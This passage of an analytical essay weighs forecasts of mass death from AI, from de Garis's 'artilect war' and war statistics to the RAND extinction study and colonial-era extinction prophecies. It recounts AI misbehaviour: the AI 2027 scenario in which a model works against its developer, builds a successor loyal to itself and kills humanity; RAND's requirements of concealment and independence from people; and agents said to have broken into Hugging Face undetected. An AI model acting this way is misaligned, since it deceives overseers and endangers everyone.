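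Deprivation can happen without war or malice if machines or their owners take what people need to live and governments let them. It can happen even when food is fairly plentiful. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had nearly as much food in 1943 as in earlier years, but that the price of rice had risen far beyond what labourers earned. Some 3 million people died. In Moravec's free market, robots would bid up the price of everything, and people without property would likewise be unable to afford food. Sen later observed that democracies with a free press don't have famines because their governments fear the voters, a fear that gradual disempowerment would remove.

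A population can shrink without early deaths. If couples have one child each because land and housing cost too much, the population roughly halves every generation while everyone lives out a normal life, and humanity could eventually die out this way. Deprivation would kill billions only if the shortage arrived faster than birth rates could fall. De Garis suggested one such shortage in *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, where he told Bayley that artilects might decide that oxygen was bad for their circuits and get rid of it, giving people as little thought as he gives the bacteria in his carpet.

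Deliberate killing requires the most of the machines. They must have a goal that people's deaths would serve, the means to kill, and a way to keep running when nobody is left to operate the power stations. Competition might give them the goal, if people stood in the way of their expansion, but it doesn't give them the means to kill or a way to run without people.

### De Garis's war

The best-known forecast of billions of deaths is about a war between humans. De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a paper from 2008, predicts that the question of whether to build artilects will dominate world politics this century, much as the question of who should own capital dominated the last two. He expects people to form three camps. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, which they regard almost as gods. "Terrans" want to prevent it, because artilects might come to see humans as pests and exterminate them. "Cyborgs"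 want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. (De Garis sympathises with both main camps, but would rather have artilects than not.)

Some Cyborgs hope to avoid the conflict by having everyone become an artilect, which would leave nobody to replace. De Garis thinks Cyborgs would bring the war closer, because Terrans would see little difference between an artilect and a person whose brain is mostly machine, and Terran parents would be horrified to see their children turn into something alien.

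In his account, household robots get noticeably smarter every year, and the robot industry becomes the world's largest. The American and Chinese defence ministries can't let each other get ahead in robot soldiers, so neither stops developing them. Political parties form over whether to stop. Then people begin to sabotage robot factories and assassinate company heads. The Terrans see that they can win only before artilects exist, so they seize power in a worldwide coup and start exterminating the Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists have followed the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves, and the resulting war kills billions.

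In de Garis's scenario, people do the killing, and they start before the machines are powerful enough to threaten anyone. He told Bayley that he rejects the "Terminator scenario" of humans against machines because people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart. His forecast therefore depends more on what people are willing to kill for than on what AI can do, and he has little evidence about people's willingness to kill.

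His evidence is a vote he holds at the end of his talks. He asks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and the audience usually splits between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend a talk about artilects are not a representative sample of humanity, and raising a hand requires no sacrifice. He also reports that most of them feel torn, as he does, and people who feel torn about a cause seldom make good soldiers for it.

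In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of human lives. Even leaving aside the other objections to mass murder, this reasoning is flawed because a purge could start a far deadlier war. Suppose the purge would kill 5 million people, and artilects would otherwise kill all 10 billion people alive at the time. The purge would lead to fewer expected deaths than waiting if the chance that artilects do this is above 0.05% (5 million / 10 billion). But if the Cosmists are armed and the purge starts a war that kills 5 billion, the chance has to be above 50%, and the Terrans also have to win. Terrans who have read de Garis will know that the Cosmists will be ready. The case for striking first therefore weakens as more people believe his forecast, much as the threat of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike.

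The coup is also hard to fit into the story. The Terrans take over a global government that de Garis thinks will probably exist by the middle of the century, although in 1990 he thought a world state was unlikely to arrive in time to ban artilects. If such a government exists, the Terrans could campaign for it to ban artilects and inspect laboratories. The scenario has to explain why politics fails to achieve this, and "economic and military momentum" is a weaker explanation once a single government rules the world.

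### Extending the line

De Garis bases his forecast of billions of deaths on a graph of deaths in major wars, which he extends to the artilect war. It shows 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, 50 to 100 million in the Second, and "Billions" in the artilect war. He calls this last toll "gigadeath" and says it would be typical of any major war late in this century, whatever the war was about.

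He gives no equation, but his figures imply one. Suppose the Napoleonic Wars killed 1 million people in 1815 and the Second World War killed 75 million in 1943. Deaths then grew 75-fold in 128 years, so they doubled every

128 / log₂ 75 ≈ 20.5 years

On this line, a major war would kill 1 billion people in about 2020, 10 billion (roughly everyone alive) in about 2088, and 15 billion by 2100, which is far more people than there will be. The growth must therefore slow at some point, but three wars are too few to estimate when.

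The dates also depend heavily on the starting figure. Estimates of deaths in the Napoleonic Wars are usually several million when they include civilians. If the true number was 4 million, deaths doubled only every 30 years, and the line reaches 10 billion deaths in about 2157 instead of 2088.

A larger problem is his choice of wars for the graph. The table adds three that he left out. It uses his figure for the Napoleonic Wars and the range that historians usually give for the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war. The other numbers come from *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), which collected estimates for 565 conflicts over two thousand years.

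| War | Deaths | Share of people then alive |
|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 3rd century | 38 million | 19% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 5% |
| Napoleonic Wars, to 1815 | 1 million | 0.1% |
| Taiping Rebellion, China, 1850–1864 | 20–30 million | 2% |
| First World War | 15 million | 0.9% |
| Second World War | 73 million | 3% |

The old figures are very rough. The An Lushan toll is based on tax censuses, and the rebellion may have reduced the number of census officials as well as the population. Cirillo and Taleb say the toll could be ten times too high.

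The death tolls of de Garis's three wars still rise when measured as a share of world population, from 0.1% to about 3%, and a line through those shares reaches 100% in about 2070, sooner than the line through the deaths. Adding other wars weakens the trend far more. The Taiping Rebellion killed more people than the First World War, half a century earlier and mostly with simpler weapons. His line gives only about 4 million deaths for a war of that date. If the line started with the Taiping Rebellion, at 25 million deaths, it would not reach 10 billion until about 2326. As a share of world population, the deadliest war in the table took place some 1,700 years before the atomic bomb.

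Researchers disagree about whether to divide war deaths by world population at all. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who studies the statistics of war, points out in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that doing so amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. Because the world's population has grown so much, dividing by it also makes violence seem to decline in almost any data. But the share of people killed is the relevant number for judging how close a war came to killing everyone.

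The decades since 1945 fit the line worst. The line implies about 300 million deaths for a major war in 1985 and a billion for one in 2020. The deadliest wars since 1945, such as those in Korea, Vietnam and the Congo, each killed at most a few million people. De Garis could reply that his line applies only to world wars, and that none of these was one. The line would then estimate how many people a world war would kill, but give no reason to expect one.

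De Garis's totals for the twentieth century don't agree either. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he extrapolated from about 200 million political deaths, including purges and genocides, but in 2008 he put the total at 300 million. The inconsistency hardly affects his result, because with a doubling time of 20.5 years, a 50% difference shifts a date by only 12 years. A more important problem is that he extended both the toll of a single war and the total for a century to "billions" without saying how these two quantities are related.

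He applied the same method to computers, where we can now check it. The number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every year or two, a pattern known as Moore's law. From this, de Garis expected engineers to store one bit of information on one atom by about 2020, so that a handheld object could hold a trillion trillion bits. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in a laboratory in 2017, but the largest drives on sale today hold around 10^15 bits, about a billion times fewer than he predicted. AI became powerful without atomic memory, so this doesn't refute his belief in artilects. But the forecast failed within twelve years, which makes it harder to trust a smooth curve over a hundred.

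### What the statistics of war can say

A series of ever larger wars can appear even if nothing about war is changing. Suppose the size of each war is a random draw, like a number from a hat. The first war is automatically the largest so far. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of beating it, the third has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on. After n wars, the expected number of record-breaking wars is

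1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

If death tolls were random draws, 565 wars would be expected to include about 7 records, meaning wars deadlier than any before them. A line drawn through the records can only rise. De Garis's three wars form such a line only because he left out the Taiping Rebellion. Cirillo and Taleb found that the pattern of records in their 565 conflicts was consistent with random draws.

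New records also tend to be much larger than old ones, because wars vary in size far more than most things do. Clauset gives a comparison with height. If Americans had the same average height as now but varied as wars do, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. The mathematical form of this is a power law. Clauset fitted one to the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting only battle deaths. Among wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the fraction with more than x is

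(x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

The fraction of wars that kill at least a given number of soldiers falls to about 30% of what it was when that number becomes ten times as large. So about three in ten of the wars that kill 100,000 soldiers go on to kill a million, and three in ten of those kill 10 million. Human height varies far less than this, since nobody is even twice as tall as the average person.

Averages are unreliable for such distributions. If the curve that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to their data went on forever, the average war would have infinitely many deaths. No war can kill more people than there are, so they capped the curve at 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015, after scaling the death toll of every conflict up to that population. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths on this scale, the recorded average is 18 million, but the capped curve implies 37 million. The curve's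 average is higher because it allows for enormous wars that have not happened so far.

This also makes it hard to tell whether the world has become more peaceful. Clauset calls a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter. Nineteen such wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Many scholars call the period since 1945 the "long peace". To test whether chance could produce such a lull, Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars but gave each one a size drawn at random from the recorded sizes, and repeated this many times. In 62% of the simulated histories, there was a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real one.

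The long peace could therefore be luck. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, estimated that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could tell from the numbers alone that it wasn't. Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from waiting times. In their data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied so widely that several decades without one are little evidence of a lower risk. A statistics blog at the University of Oslo reaches partly different conclusions from Clauset's data, so the matter isn't settled. Even a test that finds no trend can't prove that there is none, because with only 95 wars, a real and valuable decline in the risk could easily go unnoticed.

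If the risk has stayed the same, Clauset puts the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million, at 43% per century. He also estimated how long we would have to wait for a war with a billion battle deaths, and the formula gives a rough check on his answer. Of the 95 wars, 51 had more than 7,061 deaths. About 0.19% of wars that large would reach a billion, which is about 0.1% of all wars. With a new war every 1.91 years, one with a billion battle deaths would happen every 1,900 years on average. There is an even chance of one within about 1,300 years. The average is higher because some waits would be very long.

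Clauset's own median wait is 1,339 years, according to Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, which also reports a 5% chance of a wait of less than 400 years. That 5% looks too low. If the annual chance is constant, a median of 1,339 years implies about a 5% chance within the first 100 years.

De Garis counts all deaths in a war, including civilians. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, more than four times its battle deaths. If that ratio held, a war that killed a billion people would involve only about 230 million battle deaths, and the median wait for one would fall to about 600 years. All these numbers come from applying a formula to wars many times larger than any on record. Clauset told Nautilus that nobody should use the billion-death figure as a prediction. He sees it as a test of the assumption that the rules of war don't change. He thinks the assumption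 fails for the distant past, because if the rules had always been the same, so large a war should have happened by now.

Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined, accepts much of this. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* quotes him as saying that a war that kills a billion people is extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". His critics accept that battle deaths have fallen since 1945. Neither side has grounds for drawing de Garis's line. In his part of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, Cirillo recommends using the statistics of extremes to make cautious forecasts without naive extrapolation.

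But we can't infer from past wars how AI would change the odds. Cirillo and Taleb note that a Roman war could not have reached Australia, while people today have the connections and technology to kill everyone. AI could make war more likely by frightening states into striking first, or less likely by making treaties easier to monitor. A constant rate estimated from the wars of 1823 to 2003 includes neither effect.

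### Could machines kill everyone?

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of the early thinking about nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They had based it on their view that humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

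The researchers considered whether an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. They concluded that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world, and that ordinary climate change would too. They judged engineered disease a plausible threat, though isolated communities would be hard to reach. They also found that deliberate warming far beyond anything now under way could make the Earth uninhabitable. In their view, causing human extinction by any of these means would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident.

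The team set a very high bar for extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors might be enough to restore the species. A nuclear war that killed most of humanity would therefore not count as extinction, although it would be as bad as anything de Garis forecast. So while the study is somewhat reassuring about extinction, it offers little reassurance that billions of people won't die.

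Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, and says the attempt would fail if any one were missing. The AI would need to have extinction as its objective. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to survive without people, because it would still have work to do after society had collapsed. He thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to.

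The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face fell far short of this list. It took a week to identify them, which is some evidence about AI's ability to avoid detection. But they weren't trying to kill anyone, they controlled no factories or weapons, and they ran on computers that people could switch off.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on such dangers, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the study should have focused on whether humans lose control. An AI that already governed would not need a clever weapon or a surprise attack, since rulers have killed whole populations with simple means. It would also not need to hurry. Isolated communities might outlast an epidemic, but they would find it much harder to outlast a hostile government that never ended.

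This is a good objection to the study's method, because Vermeer's team imagined an AI that attacks while people can still resist. If people are disempowered first, two of the four requirements, control of physical systems and human cooperation, may be met before any killing begins. But someone still has to explain how an AI would gain that much control and why it would then want people dead. The reply's claim that humans would probably never regain control also needs more support, since human dictatorships have often looked permanent shortly before they fell.

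The two camps disagree about policy. Vermeer would not shut AI development down, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic monitoring and research on AI safety, which would help even if AI never threatened anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the present course unacceptably likely to end in extinction and says governments should build the ability to halt dangerous AI work. RAND examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, so its answer can't settle which camp is right about how likely that is.

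### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The most widely read scenario of deliberate killing is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and in late 2027 it finds evidence that its best model is working against it. A small committee has to decide whether to slow down while a Chinese rival is only months behind. The story has a separate ending for each choice. Kokotajlo and his co-authors first wrote the one in which the company keeps racing, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome.

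In the race ending, the committee decides to carry on. The model designs a successor loyal to the model instead of the company. Officials come to rely on the successor's advice because it is usually right, and much the same happens in China with its own AI. The two countries compete to build robot factories, then sign a peace treaty that their AI systems negotiated, and the systems in effect merge. In 2030 the combined AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

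*AI 2027* and de Garis's story both begin with rivalry between America and China, but in *AI 2027* nobody fights a war over whether to build the machines. De Garis expected people to become alarmed in time, whereas in *AI 2027* the people in charge are alarmed and continue anyway. The AI also ends up with all four things on Vermeer's list. People hand over most of them, and the robot factories then let it operate without human help. In that respect the story resembles gradual disempowerment, compressed into about three years.

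The speed is the easiest part to doubt. An AI could perhaps redesign itself in weeks, but factories need ore, cement and electricity, and people have to build the first ones. If robots took twenty years to replace human industry instead of three, the AI would depend on people for most of that time, and people would have many more chances to discover its plans.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have changed their minds about timing, mainly for the software. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo already thought 2028 more likely than 2027 for an AI that could do all of a company's programming. In December 2025 they released a new model that put this milestone several years later than their original one had. In April 2026 they moved their estimates earlier again, because AI systems were improving at long tasks faster than they had assumed. These revisions didn't change the order of events in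 the race ending, but they do affect one of its premises, since the committee votes to carry on partly because it believes there is no time to reach an agreement with China.

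## Can predictions of mass death do harm?

In *AI 2027*, the committee's belief about the future helps bring it about. Forecasts of mass death have affected real events too. Many educated Europeans in the nineteenth century predicted that "superior" peoples would wipe out "inferior" ones, and their predictions made it easier to excuse the killers. Several critics now find similar faults in forecasts about AI. But if the danger from AI is real, keeping quiet about it could do far more harm than any forecast, so it matters which features of the old predictions made them harmful.

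### Darwin on extermination

In *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871), Darwin predicted that within the next few centuries "the civilised races of man will almost certainly exterminate, and replace, the savage races". He was answering an objection to his theory, that a wide gap separates humans from apes with no living creature in between. He replied that such gaps open when the intermediate forms die out, and that this one would widen because Europeans would exterminate other peoples and the great apes would disappear too. He placed Black Africans and Aboriginal Australians nearest to the gorilla, a false and racist ranking.

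Darwin predicted extermination but did not recommend it. He detested slavery, and his journal of the *Beagle* voyage records his disgust at the Argentine army's massacres of Indigenous people. But he wrote about the coming deaths as if they were a natural process, and did not suggest that anyone could prevent them.

A later chapter of *The Descent of Man* explains how Darwin thought a people dies out. Many checks already hold back the growth of every population, he argued, so even one slight extra cause of death will make its numbers fall, and falling numbers lead to extinction sooner or later. But in the ecological model of competition, a population that loses part of its room shrinks to a lower level and can stay there, so extinction doesn't follow from falling numbers alone. Darwin also claimed that "savages" are too opposed to changing their habits to counteract whatever is killing them.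 His forecast of extinction depended heavily on this claim, which turned out to be wrong.

### The "doomed race"

Colonists and politicians had been saying similar things for decades. The British MP J. A. Roebuck wrote in 1849 that when Europeans meet any other type of man, "that other type disappears". Scientists had recently established that extinction is a normal part of nature, which gave older talk of vanishing peoples a new urgency, according to Qureshi's *Dying Americans* (2013).

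In Australia, the belief that Aboriginal people would die out arose after the colony was founded. Watkin Tench, an officer who arrived with the first convict ships in 1788, thought Aboriginal people sharp-witted and hoped that reason and religion would eventually reach them. In *Imagined Destinies*, McGregor (1997) traces how white Australians came to regard Aboriginal extinction as decreed by God or nature, rather than as dependent on how people acted. They could see that numbers were falling, but McGregor argues that their certainty came mostly from ideas about race and progress. Australian children still learned at school in the 1950s that Aboriginal people were dying out.

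The literary scholar Patrick Brantlinger describes in *Dark Vanishings* how such a forecast could excuse people. Violence and disease were plainly killing Indigenous people, but many writers preferred to blame the victims' own customs. If a people was destroying itself, or nature had condemned it, the settlers who took its land could be seen as only hastening what would have happened anyway.

In December 1829, President Andrew Jackson told Congress that the Cherokee, Choctaw and Creek would surely dwindle away, as other tribes had, if they stayed within the southern states. This warning became a reason for removing them. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act the next year, and Brantlinger regards the belief in extinction as its ideological basis. When soldiers forced the Cherokee west in 1838 and 1839, perhaps 4,000 out of some 16,000 people died.

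Predictions that a people would die out could lead even sympathetic observers to offer comfort instead of trying to save them. In 1856, Isaac Featherston, a doctor and politician in New Zealand, said that compassionate colonists had a duty to "smooth down" the dying pillow of the Māori. In the United States, the statistician Frederick Hoffman argued in 1896 that Black Americans were heading for gradual extinction. His employer, the Prudential insurance company, used his findings to justify turning Black customers away. The Black population grew from about 7.5 million in 1890 to more than 40 million by 2020.

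Nobody can say how many deaths the doctrine caused, because settlers wanted land and would have taken much of it whatever they believed. The same forecast also moved some people to help, though that help could take the form of colonisation. Brantlinger notes that the British government backed colonial projects in New Zealand partly because it thought a stronger imperial presence would protect the inhabitants.

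### What the censuses found

| People | Around the lowest point | Recent census |
|---|---|---|
| Māori in New Zealand | 42,000 (1896) | 887,000 (2023) |
| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia | Roughly 75,000 (estimate for the early 1930s) | 813,000 (2021) |
| American Indians and Alaska Natives in the United States | 237,000 (1900) | 3.7 million, or 9.7 million with those who also gave another race (2020) |

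These counts are not strictly comparable. Early census-takers missed people, and modern ones let people state their own identity, so part of the growth comes from people of mixed descent who claim an identity their grandparents hid. But if the groups had died out, these changes could not have given them hundreds of thousands of members.

The English politician Charles Dilke gave numbers in *Greater Britain* (1868), so his claims are easier to check than Darwin's. He wrote that in twenty years hardly a Native American "of pure blood" would be alive. The United States census of 1890 counted about 248,000 American Indians. He also put the Māori population at 200,000 in 1840 and 20,000 in his own day. If it had kept falling at that rate, 90% in under thirty years, only about 2,000 Māori would have been left by 1900. But a census in 1858 had already counted about 56,000, and demographers now put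 the 1840 population well below 100,000. Dilke's first figure was too high and his second too low, which made the decline look much steeper than it was.

The decline was real, and some peoples did disappear. The last known member of the Beothuk of Newfoundland died in 1829. Elsewhere, survivors gained immunity to the new diseases, wars ended, and governments eventually stopped some of their worst practices. The forecasters had left out what people might do, including the people they expected to die. Māori doctors such as Māui Pōmare, for example, led public-health campaigns in the early twentieth century.

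### Ehrlich's famines

The American biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) to try to stop a disaster. The book begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any crash programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

The death rate fell from about 12 or 13 per 1,000 people in the late 1960s to under 10 by 1990. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed several million people over those two decades, far fewer than forecast. India, which Ehrlich thought close to hopeless, raised its wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely by planting new high-yielding varieties.

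A failed forecast of this kind may have worked as a warning, but this one came too late to deserve most of the credit. India had imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966, two years before the book came out. Earlier worries about population deserve more credit, since they had helped persuade American foundations to pay for crop research.

Ehrlich's certainty affected the remedies he favoured. He praised a proposal for "triage", under which America would send no more food to countries judged beyond saving, including India. American wheat had just helped India through two years of drought. If Washington had adopted triage then, people would have starved because of a forecast that they would. He also thought America should have offered helicopters and surgical instruments for a plan to sterilise every Indian man with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause".

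During the state of emergency of 1975 to 1977, India sterilised more than 8 million people in a single year. Officials threatened many of them with the loss of pay, licences or housing. Historians don't treat Ehrlich's book as the cause. Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008) describes a network of foundations, aid officials, international agencies and Indian planners that was setting targets for sterilisation and contraception before Ehrlich wrote. President Johnson had already used food aid to press India on family planning. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the projections that influenced China's one-child policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist who drew on European work related to *The Limits to Growth*, a different forecast of collapse. Ehrlich can fairly be blamed for defending coercion to a very large readership and helping to make it respectable in the West.

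### Does AI inherit this history?

The philosopher Stephen Cave thinks part of it survives in the word "intelligence". *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces the idea that cleverness confers a right to rule from Aristotle, who used it to defend slavery, to the colonial powers, who used it to justify conquest. Intelligence tests later served the same purpose. Carl Brigham used the scores of American recruits from the First World War to rank races, and his book contributed to stricter immigration laws before he admitted the analysis was baseless.

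People who have absorbed this idea, Cave suggests, will naturally expect cleverer machines to enslave them. He adds that affluent white men, who are prominent among those warning about superintelligence, have the most to lose, because claims of superior intellect have long justified their position. H. G. Wells had made the connection with conquest in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), where he asks readers who are horrified by the Martians to remember what Europeans did to the Tasmanians. (Wells wrongly believed that no Tasmanians had survived. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in 2021.)

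Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular books by researchers such as Moravec, who promise that machines will bring a paradise and that people will eventually have to move their minds into machines. Geraci finds these promises nearly identical to Jewish and Christian prophecies in which a corrupt world ends and the faithful receive new bodies in a better one. He reads de Garis's artilect war in the same way.

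Geraci and Robinson, in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, present a set of papers on this theme, including one by Syed Mustafa Ali, who thinks Geraci has neglected race. Ali takes "the world" whose end people fear to be the global order that Europeans began to build by conquest after 1492. He sees talk of existential risk as partly a response to the feeling that white dominance is under threat, and as a way of keeping authority with the people who offer to save everyone else. He develops the argument in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024) and sketches how people might oppose AI understood in these terms.

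Ali says this anxiety contributes to such talk but isn't its only cause. Even that weaker claim seems hard to test. He points out that the people who make these forecasts are mostly white, Western and male, but so are many people who dismiss them. His question about whose world is ending is more useful. Many Indigenous peoples have already lived through the deaths of most of their members, so a forecaster who calls mass death unprecedented is forgetting them.

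The obvious reply to all three is that a belief can have disreputable origins and still be true. Cave accepts a version of this, saying that the racist uses of intelligence testing don't discredit the whole science. The replacement claim also doesn't depend on a theory of who deserves to rule. A machine that does the accounts for a tenth of the price puts the accountant out of work whether or not anyone admires its intelligence. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a forum essay, argues that the philosopher Toby Ord's warnings about AI resemble those of some evangelicals more than those of climate scientists, but still concludes that AI poses a very real risk.

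The colonial history does bear on the truth of one premise, though. Roebuck's rule that the other type disappears has the same form as Moravec's claim that species almost never survive superior competitors. The Māori are a counterexample to Roebuck's rule, as opossums are to Moravec's claim. A defender can reply that Māori could learn whatever settlers knew, marry them and eventually outvote some of them, while people may have no such options with machines. This is a good reply, but it makes the outcome depend on particular facts about machines and institutions rather than on a law of nature.

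Some warnings of mass death have been sound. From August 2010, the American government's famine early-warning network repeatedly warned that Somalia was heading for disaster. Donors were slow to respond, and about 260,000 people died. Withholding those warnings because Ehrlich had been wrong about India would have helped no one.

### "It will happen anyway"

In the colonial case, the forecast excused the people who were causing the deaths. AI developers can use a similar excuse. If somebody will build the dangerous machine anyway, a company that builds it seems to add nothing to the danger. And according to premise 4, a company that stopped would only lose its place.

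Each company's excuse, that stopping alone would barely change the odds, can be true even when the companies together are responsible for the whole risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, and that it would fall to 19% if one company stopped and to zero if all of them did. One company's withdrawal would still prevent an expected 80 million deaths, which is 1% of 8 billion people.

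A company might answer that if it left, a more reckless rival would take its place and the risk would rise. This could be true, and unlike the claim that the outcome is inevitable, it is a claim about rivals that outsiders can examine. It also gives the company a reason to support rules that bind everyone. The forecast does harm when a company also uses it to reject those rules, on the grounds that nothing can be done.

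### How a forecast can feed a race

Fear of mass death has started weapons programmes before. American and British scientists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for that reason, and the work continued.

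Warnings about AI may have had a similar effect. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has spent two decades warning that AI could kill everyone, with doing more than anyone to speed up advanced AI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the effect is plausible, because anyone who warns that a machine could overpower humanity is also saying that it would be extremely powerful.

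A small model shows when a forecast of a race would make the race happen. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 3. A country that races alone gets 8, while the one it leaves behind gets 0. If p is the chance that the other country races, then holding back is better on average when

10(1 − p) > 8(1 − p) + 3p

which means that p has to be below 0.4. Suppose both governments think the chance is 30%. They both hold back. Then a respected institute announces that a race is coming, both raise their estimate to 50%, and both start racing. The institute turns out to be right, and each country ends up with 3 instead of 10.

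The result depends on the payoffs. If a country that raced alone got 12 instead of 8, racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did, and the forecast would make no difference. So people who think governments or companies are bound to race have little reason to fear saying so, while those who think the outcome is still open have more reason to avoid announcing that it is settled. In the same model, credible news that the other side is holding back can stop a race, which is one reason to publish evidence of restraint as well as predictions of conflict.

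### Despair

If people believe that nothing can save them, they may stop trying. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction by AI have failed to produce a lasting public movement. They say that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, are bad at imagining exponential growth, and can't connect an abstract catastrophe with their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

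That is useful to campaigners, including some of the researchers, but a message can fail to motivate people without making them despair. A person's response to a message in a survey is also weak evidence of what they will do a year later.

Research on fear in general is more encouraging. In a 2015 review, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on frightening messages, mostly about health. The messages usually changed attitudes and behaviour, and they worked better when they also told people what they could do. They found no conditions under which the messages backfired. But a smoker can quit, while few readers can do much about an arms race by themselves, so a forecast of death by AI needs to describe collective action in detail.

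### Violence

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who they said then went to OpenAI's offices and threatened to burn them down. Officers found a manifesto advocating the killing of AI executives and investors, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). Prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Details about his mental health emerged at a hearing on 8 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

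Prosecutors say he feared that AI would cause human extinction, according to Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO*. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports on an online essay attributed to him and on his links to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. The essay compares AI to colonial conquest. It argues that building a superior machine is madness because more advanced civilisations have often met less advanced ones with "conquest and genocide", and it praises the warrior who is willing to kill for his ideas. He had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum over about two years, and a moderator had warned him about one of them. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that people with legitimate fears become more dangerous when they have no peaceful outlet.

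Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was going to be killed. There was no violence or arrest. Ellis and colleagues also found records of several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some threats against AI companies are unrelated to extinction. One man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic employees over what he claimed was a theft.

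Altman responded that "words have power too", according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Hints 'AI Anxiety' Behind Attack On His Home*, and mentioned a recent critical article about himself. He also called public fears about AI justified and asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric, The Indian Express reported in *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house*. In 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If forecasts of extinction inspire violence, the companies that have made them share some of the responsibility.

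One alleged attacker is not enough to show that forecasts cause attacks, since millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone and almost none of them have hurt anybody. But some forecasts make violence easier to justify. A reader who accepts that everyone will certainly die, that a few named people are responsible and that no law or protest can stop them may conclude that killing those people would save billions. De Garis's Terrans reason this way. A forecaster who claims certainty and rules out peaceful remedies supplies two of the premises of this argument. The argument is still bad, because other executives would soon replace those killed and the killings would set back efforts to regulate AI.

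### Do stories of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics also argue that frightening stories about the future draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as spreading false information or discriminating against job applicants. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. All of them then said how worried they were about various dangers.

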